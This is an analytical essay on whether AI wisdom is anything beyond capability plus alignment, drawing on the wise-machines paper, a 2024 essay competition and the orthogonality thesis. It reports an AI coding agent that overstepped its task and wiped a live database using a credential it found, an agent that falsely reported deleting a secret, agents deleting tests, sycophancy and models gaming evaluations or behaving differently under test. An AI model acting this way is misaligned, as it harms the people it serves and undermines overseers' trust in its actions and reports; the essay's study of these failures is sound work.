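# Is wisdom in AI anything more than capability plus alignment?

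## What the reduction claims, and the proposal it answers

Advocates of machine wisdom, several of them psychologists, propose that AI research aim for systems that judge well when a problem has no clear answer. They regard this as a different goal from making systems more intelligent or giving them good values. Some skeptics reply that nobody can build something so vague. Others offer a reduction, arguing that a wise system is a capable system with the right goals, and that the word "wisdom" adds nothing because researchers already work on both capability and goals.

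A mishap from April 2026 shows where the disagreement lies. Jer Crane, the founder of a small software company, PocketOS, gave a routine task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was running as a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer by itself. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was working in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system, when it hit a credential that did not match. Without asking, it looked for its own fix and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then deleted the company's live database and the backups in nine seconds. The story rests on Crane's own account in a post on X, which Ticong relayed in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026).

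Most people would call this clever and unwise, but it is harder to say what the agent lacked. Perhaps it lacked ability, and a better engineer would have known what the token gave access to. Perhaps it had the wrong priorities, and an agent that gave enough weight to Crane's business would never have risked the database. Or perhaps it had enough skill and no harmful goal, but failed to notice that it was guessing when it was about to do something very hard to undo. Advocates of machine wisdom think this kind of failure should have its own name and be studied separately. The skeptic thinks that noticing a guess is one more ability, and that nothing else needs explaining.

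### Capability, alignment and intent alignment

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. It defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This leaves open which of the three a system should follow, which matters because a user's intentions can be bad and a community's norms can conflict.

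*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Paul Christiano, 2018) gives a much narrower definition, under which a system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this property intent alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), and it concerns only the system's motives. If a system goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the system is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned system can also make moral mistakes.

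If the PocketOS agent was simply trying to finish Crane's task, then it was intent-aligned while it deleted the database. Christiano even allowed for the failure to ask. For example, an aligned system should decide whether to ask what fruit the operator likes by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be, and it may weigh these wrongly. Under this scheme, such an error is a fault of knowledge or ability, so the skeptic can count what looked like missing wisdom as missing capability.

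Other definitions count the deletion as an alignment failure. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort uses of "alignment" into three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want, and any output short of the most competent one counts as misaligned, so the deletion was misalignment by definition. Social Judiciousness concerns whether a system creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. Takeover Avoidance concerns whether a system optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, and it grew out of worries about machines that are too competent.

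The phrase "capability plus alignment" names two different things only if alignment is about which goals a system has and capability is about how well it reaches them. A skeptic who uses "alignment" to mean Task Reliability is counting capability twice. Even when alignment is about goals, it has a weaker version, intent alignment, which requires only that the system is trying to do what its operator wants, and a stronger one, "correct values", which requires that its goals are in fact good.

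### The wise-machines paper

The main statement of the case for wisdom is *Imagining and building wise machines*, a preprint that Johnson, Karimi and colleagues posted in November 2024. The journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a revised version in 2026. The paper's eleven authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Igor Grossmann. The paper attributes four weaknesses of AI systems to a lack of wisdom: they cope badly with unfamiliar settings, explain their actions poorly, cooperate poorly and carry safety risks.

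They define wisdom by what it is for. "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," Johnson and colleagues write, since every problem would have a correct answer and the information to find it would be in plain view. Wisdom is for intractable problems, the ones that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimization. A problem can be intractable in seven ways:

| Where the difficulty lies | Kind | What blocks the calculation |
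|---|---|---|
| Goals | Incommensurable | Values conflict and share no common scale |
| Goals | Transformative | The outcome may change the preferences by which one judges it |
| Probabilities | Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes |
| Probabilities | Chaotic | Results depend heavily on small differences at the start |
| Probabilities | Nonstationary | The underlying process changes over time |
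| Probabilities | Out of distribution | The situation lies far beyond past experience |
| Computation | Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take infeasible resources |

On this account, people manage such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies work on the problem itself and produce a candidate answer. They include heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst-case scenario"; narrative thinking, in which a person builds a causal story about the situation and uses it to predict what will happen; and formal calculation. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict: "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice. People therefore need a second level of strategies to manage the first, and in this account that level is metacognition.

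Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe it as a loop in which a system assesses its own uncertainty or progress, then uses the assessment to plan, switch strategy or shift its effort. Researchers on language models often use the word for much less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it can cover anything from confidence scores to a model's remarks on its own output. The sensible test in such cases is to check exactly what the system monitors and whether the result changes what it does next.

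Johnson and colleagues say metacognition does three things. It seeks inputs, since even a simple rule of thumb needs facts to work on. It resolves conflicts between strategies by picking the one that fits the situation. And it monitors outcomes by checking whether the chosen strategy's recommendation is sensible.

The paper's worked example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague about a patient. Daphne has risk-scoring algorithms and her own judgment, but two of her strategies conflict: "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". She first recognizes that she does not understand the patient's symptoms, so her usual methods may not apply (intellectual humility). She then asks the colleague, who knows more about the patient's history than she does (perspective seeking). Before accepting his view, she considers whether something unusual about this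 patient limits the relevance of his expertise, which helps her settle the conflict (context adaptability). Finally, she adopts his view (epistemic deference). More general knowledge of hearts would not have been enough, because she lacked knowledge of this patient and had to notice that she lacked it. A skeptic can agree with every step and still say that Daphne is just practicing good cardiology.

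Outcome monitoring plays little part in Daphne's story, but an agent failed to do it in one of the experiments in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), where researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. A researcher who did not own the agent, Ash, asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some searching, it proposed resetting its entire local mail setup, checked again after the researcher approved, and went ahead. It reported that the secret had been deleted, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and Ash had cut off its own access to mail.

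The researchers' diagnosis includes all three suspected causes from the PocketOS case. They write that Ash lacked common sense, that it faced a conflict between obeying its owner and keeping someone else's secret, and that agents of this kind lack the self-model needed to reliably recognize when to defer.

Johnson and colleagues count only one kind of metacognition as part of wisdom. They call it perspectival metacognition, and it means weighing several points of view that often conflict and may share no common measure. Monitoring one's memory or checking one's reasoning is also metacognition, but it serves well-structured tasks where accuracy has a clear meaning. By this definition, PocketOS is a borderline case at best, because the agent only had to look up what the token gave access to. An advocate who treats every failure to double-check as a failure of wisdom stretches the concept.

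### Right strategies instead of "right" values

The usual hope in alignment is to give AI systems the right goals. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this can succeed on its own. People disagree about what AI should aim at, and about how to rank happiness against liberty. It is unclear whether AI should raise average well-being, raise total well-being or care for the whole biosphere. Values have also shifted so much, even in recent history, that building today's values into machines might block later moral progress. Specifying a goal is itself an intractable problem, full of unstated assumptions.

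The proposal is therefore to align AI with the right strategies. One candidate is a bias toward inaction: the system holds back if an action risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. The system then needs metacognition to regulate this rule, both to learn what the conflicting norms are and to guard against overconfidence. The proposal also calls for institutions to channel the differences between AI systems and people, much as governments and markets now channel differences among people.

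The abstract of the 2024 preprint presented this as an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values. The published paper proposes it "in addition to or perhaps instead of" alignment. That is easier to defend, because a bias toward inaction requires some view of what counts as harm and whose norms to consult, and those are questions about values.

The proposal is more tentative about how to build such a system. Ordinary training rewards a model's outputs, so a model could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without reasoning the same way. The proposal suggests training a model first to recognize when a strategy such as humility fits, and then to carry it out. Another option is to reward a model only when both its strategy and its answer are correct. The proposal also considers design changes, such as checkpoints where a model pauses to reassess if its confidence drops below a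 threshold. Tests would start from the social dilemmas that psychologists use to score wise reasoning in people, and raters would judge the reasoning as well as the result.

Johnson and colleagues concede in the paper's first box that metacognition is central to wisdom but is not all of it, because most models of wisdom also treat concern for others and the common good as central. This concession matters more to the skeptics than any of the suggestions above. To close the gap, Johnson and colleagues suggest that putting the common good first may be the most effective strategy, even for someone self-interested, when people deal with the same partners repeatedly or when reputation counts. But the argument fails in the case that worries safety researchers most, a system powerful enough to ignore both its partners and its reputation.

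### What the skeptic is claiming

A skeptic can use the paper itself to argue that wisdom is just capability plus alignment. Its glossary defines wisdom as "a suite of abilities" for solving intractable problems. Abilities count as capability, and so does metacognition, which Liu and colleagues call a hallmark of intelligence. Concern for others is a matter of goals, so it belongs under alignment. It is not obvious what else wisdom includes.

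This argument can support two claims of very different strength. One, that wisdom is just intelligence, relies only on the glossary's definitions. It is hard to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, because a brilliant system with a monstrous goal would then count as wise. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Johnson also objects that if the smartest person in the world were a toddler, nobody would hand over the nuclear codes. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a toddler also lacks knowledge and practice, which a skeptic counts as capability.

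The proposal that wisdom is intelligence plus correct values survives both objections. On this view, the brilliant monster is unwise because its goals are bad. But the proposal needs the strong form of alignment. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying ‘wisdom’*, observes that highly capable systems with intent alignment would still face some high-stakes challenges, including irreversible decisions in very unfamiliar domains, and that this is why making them "wiser" first sounds attractive. If alignment means only intent alignment, capability has to prevent every mistake that a well-meaning system could still make, including mistakes about what is worth wanting.

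Either claim can then mean three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

Reduction by definition holds that wisdom is nothing more than capability and alignment. One coherent counterexample, even a hypothetical one, would refute it by describing a system that has every relevant ability and entirely correct values but still decides unwisely. The blunders of present models cannot refute it, because defenders of the claim can always attribute them to some shortfall in ability or values. Defenders could also label whatever the counterexample lacks a "capability", but that would make the claim true by definition and therefore uninformative.

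Reduction by default is the forecast that wisdom will arrive without special work as models become more capable and ordinary alignment training improves, in large part because good judgment is worth money to the companies that sell it. The forecast could be true even if wisdom is distinct from capability and alignment. Even if wisdom is only the two combined, it might not arrive by default, because alignment itself takes deliberate work. A series of more capable and better-aligned models that judge no more wisely than their predecessors would be evidence against the forecast. Collecting that evidence requires a measure of wisdom that doesn't just measure ability.

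Reduction for engineering is the claim that work on capability and alignment would produce every training method, test and design that aiming at wisdom would. This could be false even if wisdom is, by definition, just capability plus alignment. Cardiology is entirely part of medicine, for example, but hospitals still train cardiologists. To test the claim fairly, researchers could train one system with, say, the paired reward for strategy and answer, and put the same effort into ordinary capability and alignment training for another. The claim would be refuted if the first system handled hard cases better.

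## Arguments from definition: is wisdom too vague to build?

The case against wisdom as an engineering target is that a team needs a test to know whether it has succeeded, and people who use the word "wisdom" disagree about what would pass such a test. On this view, the word doesn't define a goal that engineers could work toward.

The argument that wisdom is too vague to build is hard to combine with the argument that wisdom is just capability plus alignment. If "wisdom" has no settled meaning, nobody can be confident that it means only that. A skeptic who wants to use both arguments has to say which sense of the word each one is about.

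### Five definitions and one flood bank

A 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy provides good evidence of the disagreement. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, hosted the competition, which drew 90 entries. Its *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists the fourteen that won prizes, along with the judges' criticisms. The organizers had supplied a working definition of wisdom, "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors", but several winners preferred their own.

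In *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), Oscar Delaney objected that the organizers' definition of wisdom describes generals and logistics experts, who reason methodically towards a chosen objective. Delaney instead proposed "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics".

Rudolf Laine, who won the $7,000 first prize, argued that much of wisdom is past experience distilled into quick judgment. Laine called this amortized optimization and contrasted it with direct optimization, using terms from *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture. When a direct optimizer faces a situation x, it estimates the value r(x, a) of each action a it can generate and picks the action with the highest value. More computing power at that moment lets it consider more actions. An amortized optimizer does most of its computation beforehand,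 using past examples to fit the parameters φ of a function g. When x arrives, it just returns g(x; φ).

The Go-playing program AlphaGo combines a policy network with a tree search. The network, trained on a vast number of games, suggests strong moves for a position almost at once, and the search plays out possible continuations. There are far too many possible games to search without guidance, so the network narrows down which moves to explore. Delaney compares wisdom to the policy network, which in Laine's terms is the amortized part. But both parts of AlphaGo exist to win games, so if wisdom is like the policy network, it is one kind of capability, as the skeptic says.

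Thane Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), defines wisdom as heuristics about heuristics. Suppose someone with an early appointment is reading at 1 a.m. and reasons that one more chapter will mean only fifteen minutes less sleep. The estimate is correct each time, but the person repeats it after every chapter and is still reading at 6:40. A week later, a smart but unwise reader makes the same estimate again, while a wise reader remembers how such estimates turned out and goes to bed. Ruthenis writes an ordinary heuristic as Y → X because it works backwards from some effect Y to the X that would cause it. Wisdom then has the form (Y → X) → Y, since it takes the heuristic itself as input and predicts what will really happen to someone who relies on it.

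Jordan Arel, a runner-up, defined wisdom as having good goals, both final and intermediate. Arel thought this was equivalent to the organizers' definition, since someone whose goals were all good would have avoided every large error.

A made-up case shows how much the five differ. A town council asks an AI adviser whether builders may remove an old flood bank. The adviser, which has learned from records of thousands of river towns, immediately answers that the bank should stay. It cannot explain why, and it does not consider how reliable its quick answers are for a river like this one. Its only goal is to protect the price of land its operator owns behind the bank. The advice is right, because without the bank the next big flood would submerge the town.

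| Definition | Is the adviser wise? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers: avoids large-scale errors | Probably | It avoided a disaster, though one success may be luck |
| Delaney: forms good views intuitively | Yes | It formed a good view of an important matter at once |
| Laine: distills past experience | Yes | It drew on the experience of thousands of towns |
| Ruthenis: heuristics about heuristics | No | It never asked how far to trust its own quick answer |
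| Arel: has good goals | No | It cared about one owner's land and nothing else |

The verdicts change if the adviser reached its answer differently. If it had spent an hour modelling the river from scratch, it would still be wise by the organizers' definition but not by Delaney's, and by Laine's its answer would be mostly a product of intelligence. If it had slowly looked up similar floods in an archive, it would again be wise by Laine's definition but still not by Delaney's.

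So the second step of the vagueness argument is true, although the competition probably exaggerates the disagreement. An entrant who accepted the organizers' definition had less to write about, and judges tend to reward new ideas. Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a team could start building a system to pass any one of the five conflicting tests. But if the team announced that it had built a wise system, it couldn't expect everyone to understand the same thing by that.

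Gabriel Recchia, who won the fourth prize, largely avoided the problem of defining wisdom by proposing datasets for skills that seem relevant to it, such as detecting errors, breaking down tasks, noticing when small mistakes accumulate and spotting misleading statements. Engineers can test for each of these skills without agreeing on what wisdom is. That answers the charge of vagueness, but it also supports skeptics who claim that, for engineering purposes, wisdom is just capability plus alignment, because a capabilities team could build the same datasets without any concept of wisdom.

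The judges were divided. Bradford Saad, a philosopher, had doubted that automating wisdom was a fruitful direction but came to think it deserved more work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, wanted work that clarified the concepts, reasoned soundly and connected to experiments or working systems. Stuhlmüller estimated that the essays averaged between one and one and a half of these three.

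### Delaney's dilemma

Delaney's sharper argument is that if wisdom means careful reasoning that avoids big mistakes, it is very close to ordinary good thinking, and a second name for that isn't useful. The word names something distinct if it means intuition, but Delaney argues that early AI systems should not have that.

Other people cannot check an intuition. A person can easily report that somebody seems suspicious but often cannot say why. AlphaGo's policy network outputs preferred moves without reasons for them. Any reasons given later may be rationalizations. Delaney imagines a period when AI systems have better intuitions than people about important new questions but have not yet earned blind trust. During that period, Delaney would prefer a "Peter Singer AI", which works out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps that people can inspect, to a "Dalai Lama AI", whose many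 insights nobody can verify. An all-wise system could come later, once people had good grounds for trusting it.

David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan and another of the judges, also thought that intuition was the wrong place to look for wisdom. He was commenting on Laine's original submission, which made a bolder claim than the published version, and he objected to its link between wisdom and amortized optimization. An arrow-maker may follow an inherited method knowing that many generations have refined it and that a fresh design would probably be worse, while someone else may copy a harmful custom out of superstition. Both rely on amortized optimization, so it cannot be what makes the arrow-maker wise. Manley thought the difference was conscious, explicit reasoning about when to trust the inherited method. A further problem is that selection often favors things that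 do nobody any good, such as ideas that spread only because they are good at spreading.

This seems right, and it favors Ruthenis's definition over Laine's, since deciding when to trust an inherited method means applying one heuristic to another. Manley noted that Ruthenis can explain why an early language model such as GPT-1, which consists of amortized optimization, is not wise. But in closing remarks reported by AI Impacts, Manley wondered whether wisdom was the right concept to focus on, and preferred systems that help people reason to systems that are wise themselves.

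Igor Grossmann, one of the psychologists behind the wise-machines paper, rejects the intuition half of the dilemma because he thinks it misdescribes what people mean by wisdom. Chris Leong, who won the third prize, had worried that wisdom sometimes consists of knowing what to do without being able to explain it. Grossmann replied in correspondence that most definitions in philosophy and behavioral science do not center on intuition, and reported having evidence from many countries that people in most cultures think a wise way of deciding relies chiefly on deliberation.

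A published study from the same research program offers less support than one might hope. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends, or crowds* (Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 3,517 adults in twelve countries, including members of two Indigenous communities. Participants considered six everyday dilemmas and chose among personal intuition, private deliberation, friends' advice and the wisdom of crowds. Self-reliance was the most common preference in every society, but that category combines intuition with deliberation, and people can prefer a strategy without believing it is wise.

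Even if Grossmann is right about usage, wisdom still falls under the other half of the dilemma, as a kind of good thinking. That is less damaging than Delaney suggests, because part of a skill can be tested separately. Publishers test for proofreading, for example, although it is part of good writing. An advocate only has to say which part of good thinking they mean, and Johnson and colleagues do so by naming six strategies. The cardiologist Daphne used four of them. The other two are scenario flexibility (considering the different ways a situation could unfold) and viewpoint balancing (recognizing and integrating conflicting interests).

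Delaney's preference for careful reasoning also assumes that people can check the reasoning, which they cannot always do with language models. Johnson and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that models prompted to reason step by step often give explanations that do not match how they reached the answer. A "Peter Singer AI" with this flaw would be harder to inspect than its stated reasoning made it seem.

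### How raters score wise reasoning

Psychologists have a fairly standard way to measure wise reasoning in people. They present a social dilemma, ask the participant to reflect on what should happen next, and have trained raters score the participant's reasoning against criteria fixed in advance. The raters need not agree with the participant's decision.

*Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* gives a typical example. Participants gave advice on video, and two trained students rated the transcripts on whether the adviser recognized the limits of their own knowledge, adapted the advice to different circumstances, and considered the problem from other people's perspectives. The two raters' scores were consistent on every criterion, with Cronbach's alphas above 0.82 (the maximum is 1). The three criteria were also reasonably consistent with one another, with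 alphas above 0.71. Two students could not score "wisdom" this consistently if the term were hopelessly vague.

Consistent scoring doesn't show that the scores measure wisdom, however. Another common instrument, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, is a 21-item self-report questionnaire. According to *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, the scale's developers found high internal consistency, with an alpha above 0.90, but its correlations with other measures of wisdom were only 0.19 to 0.39, so people who score high on it are only slightly more likely to score high on the others. People's scores also shifted a good deal over time, with a correlation of 0.48 between two tests taken two years apart.

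Some of this instability may come from wisdom itself. People tend to reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own, a pattern The Financial Gazette calls Solomon's Paradox. Tests that ask a chatbot for advice therefore resemble the easier case, reasoning about someone else's problem. A test closer to the harder case would give an agent a conflict in which its own task or instructions were at stake. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that tests should include problems future agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

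Their plan to adapt the human method to AI calls for new dilemmas, since the published ones appear in training data. Other models could do the scoring instead of people if their ratings matched human ratings, which may be practical. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, asked GPT-4 and other models to code the reflections of 347 American and Canadian adults on a workplace conflict. The categories included intellectual humility, perspective-taking and the search for a compromise. The models classified the reflections well compared with expert human coders.

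*FINAL Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of self-correction, uses this kind of scoring on the models themselves. Its developers tested nine leading models under two conditions. In the first, the model answered in a single call. In the second, it reasoned, reviewed its own reasoning critically and then revised it. Three language models served as judges, with these weights:

| What the judges scored | Weight |
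|---|---|
| Error detection and correction | 25% |
| Calibration and awareness of limits | 20% |
| Integration of several perspectives | 20% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 20% |
| Structured reasoning | 15% |

On a subset of 20 tasks, the judges agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The developers concluded that self-correction is the main obstacle to general AI.

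The agreement is impressive, but 20 tasks is a small sample. The developers compare their two conditions to a placebo-controlled trial. That comparison is too generous, because a model that drafts, reviews and revises also gets more chances to solve the problem. Any improvement could come from the extra work rather than from better self-monitoring. The rubric also covers much more than wisdom in the psychologists' sense. Only the items on perspectives and awareness of limits come close to what the students were rating.

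Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu ran a test with more social content. They gave ethical dilemmas to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek and compared the answers with people's, according to Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions* (2026). The results suggested that the models may be following something like Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. Following such a rule would make their answers look conscientious on many dilemmas, but it would not show that they had weighed anything.

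### Learning to look reflective

Leong worries mainly that models would learn to game such tests. A model trained to score well could apply metacognition only enough to satisfy the raters. It might mention its uncertainty, describe the other side's point of view, propose a compromise, and then give the answer it would have given anyway.

Language models were already good at sounding balanced several generations ago. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took fifty questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and empathetic. The advice may have been better, but nobody in the study had to live with the consequences, so we can't tell from the ratings whether ChatGPT showed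 good judgment or only sounded as if it did.

Automatic scoring makes the problem worse. Developers can use a model that recognizes intellectual humility in essays to reward another model during training, and the second model then learns whatever the first wrongly scores as humility. Johnson and colleagues say that testing before release is a start but cannot replace real-world experience.

Some criteria are harder to fake than others. For example, a model either corrects a planted error or leaves it in, and an agent that says it is unsure whether a command is safe either stops to check or runs the command. These tests measure whether behavior changes after a model expresses doubt, so a model cannot pass them by tone alone. A system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could still pass.

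### The comparison with intelligence

Advocates can reply that "intelligence" is no better defined. Psychologists have argued about its definition for more than a century, yet intelligence tests are still useful. AI researchers also wrote tests of mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge without first settling on a definition, and used them to improve their systems.

The reply defeats the claim that a disputed word can never guide engineering, but it also brings in problems with how AI capabilities are measured. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. *Line Goes Up* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable as a measure of general competence across tasks. Wisdom researchers who copied the practice would have the same problem. They would also start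 from a worse position, because established intelligence tests rank people in broadly similar order, while the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale correlates only weakly with other measures of wisdom.

A deeper difference is that a mathematics benchmark has an answer key, while many of the intractable problems for which Johnson and colleagues reserve wisdom do not. Researchers can measure calibration well because they can count how often a confident answer was right. They can also count how often an agent pauses before an irreversible command, which would have been a useful test for the agent that deleted the PocketOS database. But these are the parts of judgment that a skeptic can most easily classify as capability. Advocates most need wisdom to be something distinct when two decent values conflict, as in a family dispute about money, but raters of such cases have only their own criteria to judge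 by.

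## Arguments from theory: intelligence, correct values and what may be left over

Researchers cannot yet measure wisdom well, but they can still ask what a wise agent would need besides ability and good goals. Most answers start from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay. On this view, such an AI could have any level of intelligence.

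The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long if it can rewrite itself. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that engineers would not necessarily find it easy to give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing. Orthogonality therefore bears on whether wisdom is the same thing as intelligence, but it is poor evidence about whether wisdom will develop by default.

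### What intelligence leaves out

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He distinguishes this from rationality, a term some philosophers use in a richer sense. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though he would suffer like anyone else when Tuesday came. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because his thesis requires only that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, he argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan perfectly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

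Most people would call Parfit's man unwise, so wisdom in the everyday sense requires more than this kind of intelligence. But he would stop being unwise, at least in this respect, if he cared about Tuesdays. So the example counts only against the claim that wisdom is just intelligence.

*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) calls this claim the "intelligence-completeness thesis". On this view, a truly intelligent agent already looks far ahead, considers the people its actions affect and avoids losses it can't undo, because these things affect whether it reaches its goals. Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, grants that smarter systems do these things better on average. His main reply is that intelligence is the ability to optimize for a given goal, and that wisdom involves questioning whether anyone should be optimizing for that goal at all.

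His cases support this reply unevenly. In one, a patient keeps taking painkillers for a bad back and so doesn't feel the pain that would warn of worsening damage. In another, a coding agent told to clean up a repository deletes the tests that would have revealed faults in the code. As Bostrom notes, an intelligent agent revises its subgoals all the time but usually has reason to protect its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has. The patient's final goal is presumably to be healthy, and killing the pain is a bad subgoal that better foresight would correct. The coding agent may also have lacked foresight, or its goal may have been only to satisfy the wording of the instruction, which was the wrong goal. Only something like Chang's paperclip maximizer, which fills the universe with paperclips because it has no other goal, has a fault that more intelligence could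 never fix, because it needs a better final goal.

Chang also argues that wisdom can work without intelligence, as when Odysseus binds himself before he hears the Sirens and then does not need to deliberate. But he needed intelligence earlier, to foresee what the song would do to him.

Chang's last argument is empirical. He says language models have become far more capable in three years, yet still flatter users, invent facts and use tools unsafely. If these failures persist, intelligence alone doesn't bring wisdom. But he attributes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to training on human feedback, which often rewards agreement more than correction. A model that has learned to seek approval has learned the wrong goal. This is a standard alignment failure, and a skeptic who thinks wisdom is just intelligence plus correct values would have predicted it.

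Chang proposes a layer that sits above the optimizer and rewrites its objective before it acts. He writes this as U′ = T(U; H, R, I), where U is the original objective, H is how far ahead the system counts consequences, R is whose interests it counts, and I marks irreversible losses. Other components check whether an action is admissible, pass hard cases to people and let people revise the rules. He says that this comes logically before methods that learn from human preferences, because those methods don't assess whether the preferences are wise. But deciding what a system should aim at, and for whom, is alignment in the broad sense, so the layer is a design for alignment, and perhaps a good one. If it worked better than what alignment teams already do, that would count against reducing wisdom to capability plus alignment in engineering, but Chang reports no experiments.

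### The dilemma about good ends

The skeptic can pose a dilemma to anyone who thinks wisdom is more than capability plus alignment. If being wise includes having good ends, then part of wisdom is alignment. If it doesn't, a wise system could serve any ends, and its wisdom is another capability.

The human examples of wisdom that Johnson and colleagues give illustrate both good values and capability. Willa's children are fighting over money, and she persuades them to compromise for the sake of their relationship. Much of what seems wise about her is that she cares about the right thing. Ron, a political consultant, imagines that his candidate has lost the election and then works out what might have caused the loss. Johnson and colleagues don't say whether the candidate deserves to win, and Ron's method would work just as well for a demagogue.

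Psychologists' own theories also divide wisdom into values and ability, as a skeptic would. The 2024 preprint by Johnson and colleagues includes a table of these theories. One of them, a consensus model that Grossmann helped to write in 2020, describes wisdom as thinking that is "morally grounded" and "metacognitively sound". The moral part is balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth and aiming at the common good. The metacognitive part includes attention to context, to several perspectives and to the limits of one's knowledge.

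An advocate might answer that the two parts depend on each other. For example, someone who doesn't care about other people may never learn to see things from their side. That is plausible, at least for people. But wisdom would still be a combination of the skeptic's two parts, and the skeptic never said that they develop separately. This dependence matters more for engineering, because a team might have to train the two together.

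Chris Leong, who wants researchers to build wise AI advisers, sides with the skeptic here. Leong accepts the orthogonality thesis and sees no reason it would not apply to wisdom, which would mean a wise system could have terrible goals. Leong thinks strengthening whatever internal features make a model reason wisely might also improve its alignment, but expects this to fall far short of a full solution.

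Seth Herd, who has proposed similar self-checks for agents built on language models, raised a related objection to the wise-machines paper. Metacognition can help an AI fulfil its values and stop it from acting against them, but it doesn't define those values. Herd therefore thought the paper avoided the hard part of alignment, and admitted that his own self-checks had the same weakness.

Leong replied that a wise adviser could help people work out what they value, as a wise friend might. This is a good reason to want such advisers, but it doesn't answer Herd, because an adviser with bad goals could use the same conversations to steer people toward values that suited it.

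### Whether wiser machines would be kinder

Johnson and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. In the 2024 preprint, they suggested that wiser machines plausibly would not pursue bad goals, even if smarter ones might, because people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, more cooperative and more responsive to others.

One problem is that Johnson and colleagues qualify the claim in their preprint, writing that wise people act more prosocially "especially when their motives involve pursuit of cooperation or conflict resolution". One would expect this if wise reasoning were a skill that helps people who already want to get along. The scoring may also explain part of the correlation between wisdom and prosocial behavior, since tests of wise reasoning often give credit for considering other people's views and looking for a compromise.

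A bigger problem is that everyone in these studies was human. Bostrom points out that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Nearly everyone who takes part in a psychology experiment can feel some shame and guilt and cares somewhat about their reputation, and Johnson and colleagues list these among the things that sustain human cooperation. A correlation among people who share these motives is weak evidence about an agent that has none of them.

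Language models are a less alien case because they learn from human writing, and they may pick up the link between wise reasoning and decency from it. Bostrom allowed that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit human motives, though he was thinking of brain emulations and warned that the motives could easily become corrupted. This gives some reason to expect that a model trained to reason as wise people do will also behave somewhat better. That reason weakens as further training moves the model away from its human sources, and it may not apply at all if machine wisdom takes a different form from ours. Johnson and colleagues consider this possible because machines have far more computing power and do not yet divide up thinking among themselves as human societies do.

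Johnson and colleagues have softened their position since 2024. Their preprint offered wisdom as an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values, and said that alignment might be neither feasible nor desirable as an engineering goal. A revision from May 2025 or earlier used the milder phrase "in addition to or perhaps instead of", and in it they suspected that wise social interaction might be necessary to achieve the goals of alignment. On whether wiser machines might have bad goals, they changed "Plausibly, the answer is 'no'" to "Perhaps not", and they now list as an open question whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends.

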